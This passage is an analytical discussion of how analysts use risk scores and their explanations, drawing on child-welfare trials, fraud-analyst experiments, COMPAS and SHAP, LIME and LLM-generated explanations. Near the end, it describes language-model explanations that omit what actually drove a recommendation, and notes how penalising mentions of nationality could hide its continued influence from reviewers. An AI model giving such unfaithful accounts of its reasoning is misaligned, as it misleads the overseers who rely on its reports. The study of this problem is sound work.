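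Opacity was not the only cause of what followed. Amnesty International describes a scandal in which the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and which brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, but it does not trace all of that harm to the model. The model selected more than 80,000 people, and the government has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal. The 2024 study also found that reviewers treated people selected by the model no more harshly than people whom the office had selected by other means, such as the size of their benefit. Reviewers telephoned someone about the application in 140 of 1,200 sampled cases that came from the model and in 83 of 1,200 that did not. Under such strict rules, and with so little independent information, reviewers would have struggled to clear honest families even if they had known why each score was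 high.

The weak checks also affected later scores. The junior minister's letter describes a watch list of people whose every application went to a reviewer. The office used the reviewers' conclusions to train the model on correct and incorrect applications. If a family on the list lost its benefit over a missing document, its application could become an example of an incorrect one, and similar families could score higher.

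## Whether a good track record can replace checking each case

Checking flags takes time that few offices have, so it is tempting to skip the checks if the score has usually been right before. A score's track record is its measured performance over many past cases whose outcomes the office knows. The argument for relying on it goes as follows:

1. The score predicted outcomes well in past cases.
2. Present cases resemble the past ones.
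3. The analyst cannot reliably improve on the score.
4. So the analyst may rely on the score without understanding it.

### The case for relying on results

The argument is most persuasive in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still give lithium to steady patients' moods although its mechanism remains uncertain. Theories have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved it wrong. Defenders of opaque tools conclude that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing matters more than a good explanation. They add that a doctor's judgement is often as hard to inspect as a model, and harder to test. If an office rejects the more accurate of two models because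 nobody can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) give a general version of this defence in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* Their "computational reliabilism" holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, hospital staff could have good reason to believe an opaque program that calculates chemotherapy doses if developers had compared its answers with known ones, tested whether its results depended on arbitrary modelling choices, and recorded its successes and failures, and if experts had judged it sound. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain.

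They also limit the argument, since a doctor may be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable program finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors accept the result, and both want to keep the baby safe. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Similarly, a hotline screener could accept a score of 18 as a sound estimate of a boy's risk and still have to decide whether a visit would help him.

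How much analysts can trust a flag also depends on how often past flags were right. If they have only the record of the bank's model to go on, they can conclude only that each flag has a 17% chance of being right, so they must freeze all the flagged accounts or none. Freezing them all makes sense only if missing a launderer is at least five times as bad as freezing an honest customer's account. If 99% of the flags were right, checking each case would add much less.

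### What a good record measures

A tool with an excellent track record may still be predicting something other than what the analyst needs to know. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) points out that most risk tools learn from outcomes that past decisions had already affected. Suppose that 50 of 100 children in similar circumstances would come to harm if nobody visited them. Staff visit all 100 and prevent 30 of those cases. A model trained on the records will give such children a 20% risk, and it will test well for as long as staff keep visiting. But a screener deciding whether to send someone needs to know the risk without a visit, which is 50%. If screeners see 20% and stop sending staff to these families, 50 of every 100 such children will come to harm.

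A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide which patients could go home.

Coston and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened in each case without intervention, then judging the risk model against that estimate. Their method combines a model of the outcomes with a model of which cases staff chose to act on, and it can still work if one of the two is wrong. It assumes that the data contain every fact that influenced both the decision and the outcome. They think this may be reasonable for child-welfare hotlines, whose databases hold most of the information screeners use. That seems optimistic, because Allegheny's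 screeners often described acting on something a caller had told them. The record also lacks cases whose outcomes nobody learned.

A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty because it compares what happens to similar people with and without the tool. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) argue in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that only such trials can reveal when a tool leads doctors to treat too many people. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused harm, the patient recovers and the operation looks like a success. A visit to a family that was never dangerous can look like a success in the same way.

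### A trial in a large Colorado county

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial of this kind covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five child-protection workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home within two years. For the others, the software displayed no score. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

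After the team heard the whole allegation read aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. Staff knew what kinds of data the model used but got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. They were free to ignore the score, and according to their notes, they looked it up in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills tracked what happened to the children using statewide hospital records, which neither the model nor the teams had seen. There were about 17 hospital admissions involving an injury per 100 children in the group without scores, and about 13, or 21% fewer, in the group whose teams had the tool. If the tool had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, slightly more than the 5% researchers usually accept.

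They also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can point to maltreatment into an index, including visits for injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that better care might have prevented. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a change that chance alone would produce a little under 5% of the time. For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. The result calls for some caution because Grimon and Mills chose the six components before the trial but not the way of combining them. All six kinds of visit became less frequent, although none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level by itself. Grimon and Mills found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or how often the county removed them, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large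 change in removals.

The evidence that the tool protected children is encouraging but not conclusive. For 11% of the children in the group with the tool, staff tried to look up the score but could not because the software was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as well as the children in the group without scores, which further supports the evidence that the tool helped.

#### What the workers did with the score

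Staff investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and high-scoring children were no more likely to get a visit when the team could see their scores, so extra visits to those children don't explain the result. Teams with the tool chose different children at every level of risk. Among children who were not investigated, hospital records later showed somewhat less harm when the team had the tool. Among those who were, investigators found an injury on about 11% with the tool, up from 6% without it. The investigators had not seen the scores, so this increase probably reflects a better choice of whom to visit.

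The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, staff were about four percentage points more likely to write about siblings or custody, and also more likely to use words such as "prior" and "new". Grimon and Mills think the score quickly summarized a family's history, which left the team more time to consider what had changed. The benefits appeared almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But simply seeing a number, whatever its value, could have reminded staff to think about the family's past.

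Following the highest scores automatically could also have led to repeat visits that achieved little, because the county had already investigated 30% of the children with a score of 20 during the previous year. The model predicts which children are at risk but does not estimate how much a visit would reduce that risk.

#### People and tool compared with the tool alone

The third premise is that analysts cannot reliably improve on the score. The most direct test would be to let the tool decide some cases alone, but state law made this impossible because some reports require an investigation whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what the tool would have achieved. They took the children whose teams had seen no score, ranked them by score and assumed that the tool would have selected the top 30% for investigation, the same share that staff investigated.

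Where following the tool would have led to the same choice that staff made, the outcome came from hospital records. Where staff investigated but the tool would not have led to a visit, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without one, an assumption that favours the tool. Where only following the tool would have led to a visit, they tried a range of values for how much it might have helped.

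Even on these generous terms, and under realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, the tool alone was estimated to do slightly worse than people using the tool actually did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The claim in the paper's abstract that people and tool together would outperform automation is therefore stronger than this comparison of child harm supports. The evidence on who gets investigated is clearer. The tool alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it, with no sign that those groups would have been safer as a result.

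Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should require an investigation whenever a child scores 20. Among children with that score whom staff decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff had no score, but only about 0.1 above average when they could see it. The children staff declined to investigate after seeing a 20 mostly turned out to be fairly safe, so requiring investigations would have gained little.

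This counts against the third premise, though less decisively than a direct test would. It doesn't count against the score's accuracy, since children with higher scores in the group without the tool did go on to suffer more harm. Staff could add to the score because the model used past allegations but not the present one, so everything in the latest call was new evidence. They had learned this in training. Grimon and Mills suggest that the model's narrow inputs may have helped staff and the tool complement each other.

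The 21% fall is therefore part of the track record of the whole procedure, in which a team hears the allegation first and then treats the score as a summary of the family's past. An office that told a lone analyst to always follow the score could not expect the same result, even with an identical model.

### The trial in Douglas County

An earlier trial in the same state found less. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, the county introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial. The same group of developers built the tool, and it predicted the same outcome. Vaithianathan and colleagues had tested its scores not only against removals but also against severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents involving children.

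Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated the trial. According to Grimon and Mills's summary of the results, the tool slightly shortened the teams' discussions and changed investigation rates somewhat. The trial could not show whether children were any safer, partly because the pandemic disrupted it and partly because of how it assigned cases. It randomised which team had the tool on which day, so a family reported twice might get a score only the second time. If half of all meetings had the tool, a family with three reports would have a seven in eight chance of getting at least one score. Most reports concern families the county already knows, so over time the two groups received much the same treatment, and any difference in the children's later health would have been hard to detect.

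The two trials do not really contradict each other. Douglas County's trial found modest effects on decisions but could not establish how the children fared afterwards. The larger county's trial found signs of a benefit, but it is a single study with results close to the threshold of statistical significance. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) draws on data from more than a million maltreatment investigations and concludes that the impact of these tools depends on local context. A county that buys a tool because it worked elsewhere assumes that its own families, staff and procedures are similar enough.

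### What past performance leaves out

Even a tool with an excellent local track record can be wrong about the case an analyst is reviewing, and some of the reasons for such errors don't appear in that record.

#### A fault in today's inputs

COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, depends on more than 130 factors. Rudin (2018) calculates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. With exactly 130 independent entries, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

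Most typing errors will hardly affect the score. If people made them at the same rate in past cases, the track record already reflects their average effect. But it can't show that someone entered a particular defendant's two previous arrests as 12. A new fault is worse because the track record doesn't reflect it. Tests on correct historical data could not have revealed that Allegheny County's live software would read some facts as zeros.

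#### A change in the population

Véliz and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and the model learns to rate doubtful scans from that area as serious. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra danger has gone, but the model still rates doubtful scans from the area that way, so patients have operations they do not need.

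The bank could face a similar problem even if its model still distinguished launderers from honest customers as well as before. If half the launderers moved to another bank, the base rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.25% and precision from 17% to about 9%, but the analysts' screens would look the same.

An office may take a long time to notice such a change, because it can't fully check a prediction of removal within two years for anyone reported more recently than that. But old models can keep working. The model in the Colorado trial was trained on reports made between 2010 and 2014, and its scores still tracked harm to children during the pandemic.

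In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly argues that hospitals should treat a model's performance as a set of promises and keep checking them. The developer states how closely the predicted probabilities should match real outcomes, overall and for particular groups of patients. The hospital monitors the results and agrees in advance what would make it suspend the model. Kelly also wants models to signal greater uncertainty when a case is unlike those they learned from. This is sensible advice for the analysts' office, and the uncertainty signal could help an analyst with individual cases. The rest of the monitoring can detect a problem only after the model has got enough cases wrong.

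#### Facts that the model never had

COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, so the court has to combine that with the score. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, and if so, they may give the seriousness of the crime too little weight.

The Colorado county trained its staff on this problem before the trial. State law requires an investigation when someone clearly alleges sexual abuse of a child, even if the child has no history and a low score. If a child has a long history and a high score, but the latest call doesn't describe anything that the law counts as abuse or neglect, there should be no investigation. Staff could not have used the score's past accuracy to tell which situation they were in.

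A track record averages over the details of individual cases. Children were removed from their homes after almost half of the high-risk flags from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). That figure may be exactly right for the group and still be a poor guide to the risk for a boy whose grandmother moved in yesterday to look after him.

Durán and Jongsma accept much of this. In their reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they write that doctors should at least be able to judge whether a system's output is reasonable and understand the quality of its input data. A doctor who does this is already checking individual cases. Their position therefore supports trusting an opaque tool with a good record, but not giving up those checks.

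### Models simple enough to read

Rudin would rather avoid the problem by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions in the first place. Her alternative is a model simple enough for the person using it to follow. One example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
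- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules by searching for the most accurate short list from the data. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list's false positive and false negative rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which has 130 or more factors.

A judge can see at a glance that the list leaves out the seriousness of the crime, and so knows that the seriousness is new information. Fewer entries also mean fewer chances for error. If staff mistype 1% of entries, only about 3% of forms with three entries will contain a mistake.

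Rudin's central claim is that readable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful facts. Readable models can even end up more accurate, because they help people notice and correct problems in the data. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of method changed performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and then improving the data. She suggests that the law could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs as well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

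#### Replies to Rudin

Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on readable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. They also argue that transparency only moves the problem, because if a second, simpler model shows how an opaque one works, users have to trust the second model too. This is a fair objection to explanations added afterwards, which Rudin also objects to, but it doesn't apply to the list of three rules, which has no hidden model behind it.

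Accuracy is a more serious difficulty for simpler models. Of every 100 children who later entered foster care, Allegheny County's regression put 19 fewer in its riskiest quarter than the random forest did. Someone who prefers the simpler model has to explain why being able to read it justifies that loss of accuracy. But the regression used more than a hundred variables, so screeners could not have read it either, and the comparison is weak evidence of how a very short list of rules would perform. Rudin would add that a gap measured on one fixed dataset can shrink once the builders improve the data.

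A readable model can also mislead people who take its patterns for causes. Someone who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia might conclude that asthma was protective. But the example also supports Rudin's position, because doctors who can see such a pattern can recognise it as absurd and correct it, while the same error in an opaque model could go unnoticed.

The most accurate model doesn't always lead to the best decisions, because decisions also depend on how people use the model. An analyst who can see what a simple model has missed may do better with it than with a more accurate model whose gaps are hidden. The Colorado trial did not compare readable and opaque models, so it can't show which kind leads to better decisions. Its developers used a regression because it ran faster than the alternatives, and staff never saw the weights. Staff still used the score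 well, though they knew only what kinds of data went into it and that the latest allegation was not included.

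## Whether explanations help the analyst judge a flag

The Colorado teams knew what kinds of data went into the score but not why a particular child scored high. Even when a model is too complex for anyone to read, a separate method can estimate, after the model has produced a score, which facts about the case raised or lowered it. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. Fraud-detection software may show one beside each flag, as a short list of facts with a number for the effect of each. Rudin objects that these explanations can misdescribe the model. But even an accurate one may not help an analyst tell a correct flag from a wrong one.

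### Dividing a score among the facts of a case

SHAP, the most widely used explanation method, uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who cooperate in a game. The players are the features, which are the facts about a case that the model takes as inputs, and the winnings are the predicted risk.

Suppose a merchant's model gives a payment a risk of 60 out of 100. The customer is using a new device (feature A), and the goods are going to a new address (feature B). The model would predict a risk of 10 with neither feature, 30 with A alone, and 20 with B alone.

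The two features together add 50 points, but each one's share depends on which is added first. Shapley's rule averages each feature's share over every possible order.

| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

So the explanation credits the new device with 30 points and the new address with 20. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the general formula. For a model with *d* features, the credit for feature *i* is

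φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The number of features in the set is |*S*|, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the model knows only those features. The second bracket is what *i* adds to them. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. (The sign "!" means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number, and 0! is 1.) For feature A, the set *S* is either empty or contains only B. Both have a weight of ½, so the credit is ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30.

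Under this rule, the credits always add up to the gap between the prediction and the starting point, here 60 − 10 = 50. Two features that contribute equally get equal credit, and a feature that never changes the prediction gets none.

Shapley credits can mislead an analyst who reads them as separate effects. Alone, A adds 20 points and B, the new address, adds 10. Together they add another 20, which Shapley's rule splits equally, so A is credited with 30 points and B with 20. An analyst who finds that the new address was a typing error might subtract B's 20 points and expect a score of 40, but the model would give 30.

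It is also unclear what "without A" means, because a model needs a value for every input. One version of SHAP fills the gap with values from other customers' payments, which can create combinations that never occur. Another uses only payments that resemble the one under review, so the credits partly reflect which features tend to go together in the data. A third uses a fixed reference value, and the choice of that value can change the result. These versions can explain the same score differently even when each is calculated correctly.

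LIME, another common method, makes thousands of altered copies of the flagged payment and runs the model on each one. It fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. A weighted sum cannot reproduce a complex model everywhere, but it may come close for payments similar to this one. LIME alters the copies at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested LIME with fraud analysts in *How can I choose an explainer?*, using 5,000 copies of each payment and a fixed random seed.

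They also compared the methods on a merchant's model with 111 features. An exact Shapley calculation for that many features would need more than 10³³ predictions, so they used TreeSHAP, a faster version for models built from decision trees. They also used TreeInterpreter, which follows a case down each tree and records how the prediction changes at every branch. Each method listed the six features with the largest effects. On average, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only about three of the six, although they were explaining the same scores from the same trees. LIME listed one particular feature in about 90% of its explanations, so its lists did little to distinguish one payment from another.

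### Reasons for a score and evidence about a case

An explanation gives the reasons for a score, but those reasons aren't necessarily evidence that the flag is right. A model may flag a payment because it involves a new device and a new address, but an honest customer may have just moved house and bought a phone. If the analyst has already seen those two facts, reading them again in an explanation adds no evidence of fraud.

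Explanation methods that work only from the model and its inputs cannot add facts about the customer, but they can make the existing facts easier to use. If an explanation lists three refused cards for a customer and the bank's records show none, the analyst has found an error in the data. An explanation can also name facts that have already raised the score, so that the analyst is less likely to count them twice.

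A list of six features only partly protects against double counting. The merchant's model had 105 other features, and some may have affected the score almost as much as the sixth. An analyst who treats everything outside the list as new evidence will still count some facts twice.

Explanations can also tell an investigator where to start. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a security team that found that a risk score alone was not enough, because investigators did not know whether to begin with the browser, the internet address or the event itself. The paper's system therefore gives them a separate score for each source of data. This could save time if the highest-scoring source is also where an investigator can find out whether the user did anything wrong.

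### Two early experiments with fraud analysts

Two experiments at the same online merchant, published in 2021 and 2022, tested whether explanations improve professional analysts' decisions. Both used the same three analysts and payments from late 2019. They reached rather different results because the second experiment corrected several unrealistic features of the first.

In the first study, Jesus and colleagues had the analysts review 200 payments using only the transaction data and another 200 with the model's score as well. The analysts then reviewed 900 payments with both the score and an explanation, 300 for each of three explanation methods. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

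The analysts judged 62% of payments correctly with the data alone, but only 51% once they could see the score. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%. The paper describes this as an improvement over the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the analysts were still most accurate with the data alone. They worked faster with explanations than with the data alone, taking 43 to 50 seconds per payment instead of 60, but the score without an explanation had already reduced the time to 45 seconds.

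The high share of fraud in the sample may have caused some of the poor accuracy. The analysts judged about 77% of the payments legitimate when they could see the score. That would be sensible at the merchant, where most reviewed payments are legitimate, but it guarantees many mistakes in a sample where half are fraudulent.

#### The second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the real fraud rate, which was 15% of reviewed payments, and let analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they could in their normal work. They also added two conditions to test whether the content of an explanation mattered. The software listed randomly chosen features in one condition and irrelevant ones in the other, such as the seconds on the transaction's time stamp or the last two digits of the customer's internet address. Each condition had 500 payments.

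The researchers measured the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions, rather than accuracy, because a missed fraud costs the merchant more than a refused customer does. They estimated that letting a fraudulent $100 payment through costs $300, while refusing an honest $100 payment costs about $80. The $80 combines the loss of half the purchase on average ($50) with a one in ten chance of losing $300 in future business.

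| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time (seconds) | Fraud caught | Payments escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 38.7% | 2.6% |
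| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score alone cut the average review from 79 to 51 seconds. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for every escalation, so about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations, and the analysts' own reading became only slightly faster. The score also raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, mostly because the analysts refused fewer honest customers. Those mistakes cost less than approving fraud, so the revenue lost hardly changed.

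Adding an explanation made reviews 6 to 16 seconds longer and did not reduce the revenue lost. Analysts caught 38% to 41% of the fraud with a genuine explanation and 49% with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments, so a gap of ten percentage points is only seven or eight payments.

Analysts rated the information as much poorer when the features were random or irrelevant than when the explanations were genuine, but their decisions were not detectably worse. Genuine explanations did make them feel surer. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with an explanation, but they escalated about as many payments either way.

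#### What three analysts can show

Three people cannot represent all fraud analysts, although these three were the merchant's whole team for this work. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order and had reviewed 1,000 payments between them before they saw the first explanation. Practice may account for some of the time that the score seemed to save. TreeSHAP was the first type of explanation they saw, so its slower reviews may reflect unfamiliarity. By the end, the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

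The analysts also used the explanations differently. One stopped using those that did not make sense and found that this sped up reviewing. Another read the explanations carefully and double-checked them, which may be more than a busy analyst would do at work. None got feedback on their decisions during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading.

A later simulation gives the result some support. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the analysts with machine-learning models. Each model learned to predict fraud from 1,000 payments, with or without an explanation of the merchant's score, and was then tested on another 500. The models did not do clearly better with explanations, as one would expect if explanations only rearrange information already in the payment and score. But models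 don't get tired or overlook a line on a crowded screen, so the simulation can't show whether an explanation would help a person notice something.

### More recent studies with professionals

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoided the fixed order in their 2026 study by showing the different explanations, and a version without any, in random order. The 37 participants made 3,735 reviews of cases about card fraud, credit, income and health. Only five were professional fraud analysts, so the study still provides little evidence about professionals. It compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in missing features.

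None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but with three of them the odds of participants reporting greater confidence were about 50% to 60% higher. Participants were much more likely to be wrong when the score was far from the truth, which is when an analyst most needs help.

The paper treats this as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. That somewhat overstates the results, because analysts can feel more certain without following wrong scores more often. At the merchant, analysts who felt surer with explanations did not escalate fewer payments. Still, asking analysts how confident they are would tell a supervisor little about whether the explanations work.

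Developers often judge an explanation by computed measures, such as how well it matches the model's behaviour or how few features it relies on. Explanations that scored well on these measures were not clearer to the participants, and those that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. Developers can only find out whether an explanation helps analysts by testing it with them.

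A sleep medicine study found more benefit from explanations. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings. They worked alone, with an opaque model that only marked the events, or with a "transparent" version that also showed the ten signals that had mattered most to the model within a 60-second window for each event. When the professionals used the model to check their own finished work, the transparent version improved their performance on individual events by a median of about 30% more than the opaque one, but it also took longer.

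The transparent version also displayed the model's confidence, so the explanations may not account for the whole benefit. Kraft and colleagues also measured performance against the same clinical standard used to train the model, which favours anyone who agrees with the model. Even so, the setting differs from fraud screening in a way that could explain the result. An arousal is visible on the recording, so a professional who knows where to look can check for it, but a fraud analyst who learns that the model reacted to a new device has nothing comparable to check.

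### Explanations written by language models

Language models can replace the list of features with ordinary sentences. The most cautious approach leaves the scoring to a conventional model and uses the language model only to describe how that model reached its result. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) does this, using SHAP to explain why fraud scores differ. Its evaluation covers 300 simulated payments, 100 each from the low, medium and high risk ranges. Anyone can check such sentences against the numbers behind them, but any flaws in the numbers carry over into the sentences.

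A more ambitious system has the language model recommend a decision and give reasons for it. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested this on anti-money laundering (AML) alerts in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*. For each alert, the model had to recommend dismissing it, monitoring the account or escalating the case, and cite evidence for its reasons. The alerts came from synthetic data, and no analysts took part.

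The study compared three arrangements. In the simplest, the model received only a summary of the alert and some of the transactions. In the second, the software also retrieved relevant policies, customer details and similar past cases, and the model could cite only this material. The third added a test in which the software changed or removed important evidence and checked whether the model's recommendation and reasons changed to match.

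| | Summary only | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that pointed to real evidence | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited evidence supported | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Errors in amounts, dates or thresholds | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Responded properly when key evidence was removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Escalated alerts that were truly suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |

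Retrieving evidence made the explanations much more accurate, but an analyst still could not accept them without checking them. If each sentence has an 88% chance of being supported, and the errors are independent, almost half of five-sentence explanations will contain at least one unsupported sentence. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a sentence as supported when the cited source contains the names and figures it mentions, even if the sentence draws the wrong conclusion from them.

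The last row matters most to an analyst. Even in the best arrangement, almost half of the alerts that the model recommended escalating were not suspicious, although most of the sentences given for those recommendations matched the evidence. An analyst could therefore confirm every sentence in an explanation and still escalate an honest customer.

The reasons may also have left out what influenced the model. When the software removed an important piece of evidence the model had cited, even the best arrangement responded properly only 76% of the time. In the other cases, the recommendation may have rested on something else.

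An office could encourage such omissions without meaning to. If a benefits office penalised a model whenever its explanations mentioned an applicant's nationality, those mentions might disappear while nationality continued to affect the scores, and reviewers would be less likely to notice. To find out, the office would have to change the nationality in a sample of files and see whether the scores changed.

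Researchers know less about how persuasive such explanations are to working analysts. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments on AI advice and cites several in which people trusted the advice more merely because it came with an explanation, and one in which this happened regardless of the explanation's quality. Those experiments did not test model-written reasons for risk flags. The size of the effect on professionals is uncertain, but it would be unwise to assume that fluent paragraphs with citations persuade people any less than a coloured list of features does.

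### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Their example is a maze task that Vasconcelos and colleagues had used in an experiment. A person has to decide whether there is a way through the maze, and a model predicts that there is. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the model or solve the maze. If the explanation shows the model's route, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall, without having to search for a route.

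Most explanations of risk scores don't give the analyst a way to check the score. A model that wrongly classifies a film review as positive might highlight the phrases "special effects wowed me" and "engaging", which do sound positive. The reader has to read the rest of the review to find out that the writer hated the film. Similarly, "new device, 30 points" describes part of how the model reached its score, but the analyst can't tell from it whether the score is right.

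Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed an explanation producing that benefit. In three of them the person and the model together did do better than either alone, but this also happened when people saw only the model's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The successes also came from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, and none involved risk scores.

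#### Why the cost of a check matters

A cheaper check can change what an analyst does. Suppose the merchant's analyst is looking at a $20 payment, and 15% of such payments are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs three times the payment, or $60, so approving the payment unchecked has an expected cost of 15% × $60 = $9. Telephoning the customer would settle the matter, but it takes ten minutes and the analyst's time costs $1 a minute. The call would cost $10 to save $9, so the analyst should approve the payment without it, whereas a check that settled the matter for less than $9 would be worth making.

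An explanation might show that the delivery address belongs to a parcel-forwarding company and link to that company's list of reported frauds. If the analyst can settle the matter from the list in two minutes, the check costs $2 and is well worth making. An explanation that gives only "new address, 20 points" takes time to read and leaves the cost of the call at $10. This is consistent with what happened at the merchant, where explanations lengthened reviews and did not improve decisions.

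When Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three analysts afterwards, the analysts asked for much the same thing. They wanted explanations they could easily verify against other data or compare with their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past. One analyst suggested putting all the important points in one window to save scrolling.

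#### Checking the reason and checking the flag

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it reflects how the model worked. A language model's stated reasons might have nothing to do with how it produced a score and still lead the analyst to a forged invoice. The invoice is evidence of fraud whether or not it influenced the model.

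This is right about the invoice but needs qualifying when the reasons cite facts already used in the score. If an explanation mentions two earlier referrals and the screener finds both in the file, the screener has verified the reason but has no new evidence for a visit. To avoid counting the referrals twice, the screener also needs to know what the score used, and an explanation that does not reflect the model cannot provide that information.

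A failed check can also be hard to interpret. If a model's route through a maze crosses a wall, there may still be another way out. Similarly, an analyst who finds that a customer's "new" device is an old one has disproved a reason for the flag but has not cleared the customer. The analyst then has to investigate from the beginning and may have saved no time.

Money laundering seems a promising area for explanations that analysts can check, because a scheme often consists of particular transfers that an investigator can trace. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, used more than five million synthetic transactions to test a model that treats accounts and transfers as a network. A separate method picked out the parts of the network behind each flag, and the researchers compared these with the laundering patterns built into the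 data. The average overlap was 21%, against 1% for simpler selection methods. If an explanation and a scheme each contained ten transfers, they would share three or four. An investigator would have somewhere to start but would still have to find most of the scheme. The study did not test whether analysts worked faster or better with the explanations.

Hotline screeners have less to gain from explanations, because nobody can look up whether a child will be removed from home within the next two years. An explanation could still help them check the facts behind the prediction faster. If a family's score is high because of six earlier referrals, the software could list them with a link to each report. The screener might then see within a minute that two separated parents had made all six about each other, and could ask the teacher who is calling now what she has seen herself.

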